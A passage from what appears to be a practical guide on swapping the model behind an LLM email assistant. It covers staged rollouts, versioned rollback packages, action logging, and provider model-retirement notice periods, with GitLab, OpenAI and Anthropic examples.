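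Someone also has to watch the right metrics. When GitLab replaced its own code model with Google's, its *Rollout plan to switch from our model to Google* included tracking error rates and how often users accepted suggestions. For the email assistant, the equivalent would be tracking how often Dana sends a draft unchanged, along with costs, delays and blocked tool calls.

The reasons for releasing in stages come from practice. GitLab's pages describe the company's process, but don't include a count of the bad swaps it has caught or a comparison with a simpler process. The basic argument is still strong, because a fault that reaches 1% of users does less damage than one that reaches all of them.

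### A tested way back

Turning off a flag undoes a release only if the old version still works. By release, the developer has removed the small model's workarounds from the prompt and changed the parser. If the flag changes only the model, the old model gets a prompt that no longer suits it. The model, prompt, parser and settings should therefore form one package with one version number. GitLab did part of this for Claude 3.7 by creating a new version of the prompt and a flag to control it.

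The developer should test the rollback before needing it. During the staged release, they can switch a few accounts back to the old package for an hour and run the nightly tests on it. This will also show whether the old model can handle data left by the new one, such as a forty-message thread that is too long for the old model's context limit.

Rolling back doesn't undo what the assistant has already done, such as emailing a customer to agree to a price. If a log records every action with the package version, Dana can at least find the affected customers and call them.

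When OpenAI released GPT-5 in 2025, it withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT, then brought it back after some paying users objected. OpenAI (2026) says these users needed more time to move certain kinds of work and preferred the older model. OpenAI could restore GPT-4o because it still had the model, but a developer who rents a model can't restore it after the provider retires it.

### When the provider retires the old model

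Providers regularly retire hosted models, and then the developer has to swap whether or not the new model is ready. Notice periods vary.

| Provider and type of model | Minimum notice |
|---|---|
| Anthropic, publicly released models | 60 days |
| OpenAI, generally available models | 6 months |
| OpenAI, specialized variants and image models | 3 months |
| OpenAI, preview models | Possibly about 2 weeks |

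These periods can be shorter than expected. OpenAI allows itself to move faster for safety or compliance reasons. It gave the full six months' notice for GPT-5 but only three months for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, from October 14, 2026, to January 14, 2027, and its table lists no reason for the difference. Anthropic gave exactly 60 days' notice for Claude Opus 4.5, from November 23 to January 22.

Sixty days' notice may not be enough for a model swap. GitLab allows one to two weeks for a simple update from the same provider and one to two months for a new provider or a major version with breaking changes. It also aims to finish two to four weeks before the cutoff, which leaves about four and a half to six and a half weeks of the 60 days. A two-month migration would miss that target even if it started on the day of the announcement.

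The developer can start earlier, because Anthropic publishes the earliest possible retirement date for each active model. For Fable 5.2 it is November 9, 2027, a year after release. OpenAI's machine-readable list of models can include a shutdown date for each one, so the nightly tests could check for it and send a warning. The date also depends on who hosts the model. Amazon and Google set their own dates for the Claude models they host. In early 2026, a customer on a question forum run by Microsoft (2026) worried that GPT-4o's retirement date in ChatGPT also applied to Microsoft's service, and was told that the service had a later date.

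A provider's recommended replacement may be very different from the old model. For example, OpenAI recommends GPT-6 Luna for people leaving GPT-4o or GPT-4.1. Luna is a low-cost model from a much later generation, so the developer should plan for a switch to a different model rather than a version upgrade.

As soon as the notice arrives, the developer should run the full test suite on the old model and save every reply for the case-by-case comparison. If the new model isn't ready by the cutoff, the developer may be able to keep using the old one, since OpenAI sometimes sells dedicated capacity for a retired model and another hosting company may keep it available a little longer. For the email assistant, it would be safer to have the new model write drafts for Dana to approve until it passes the test suite.

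Providers retire testing tools too. OpenAI set November 30, 2026, as the shutdown date for both its Evals service, which developers used to test models, and its store of reusable prompts. Test cases, prompts and results therefore belong in the developer's own files, next to the application's code.
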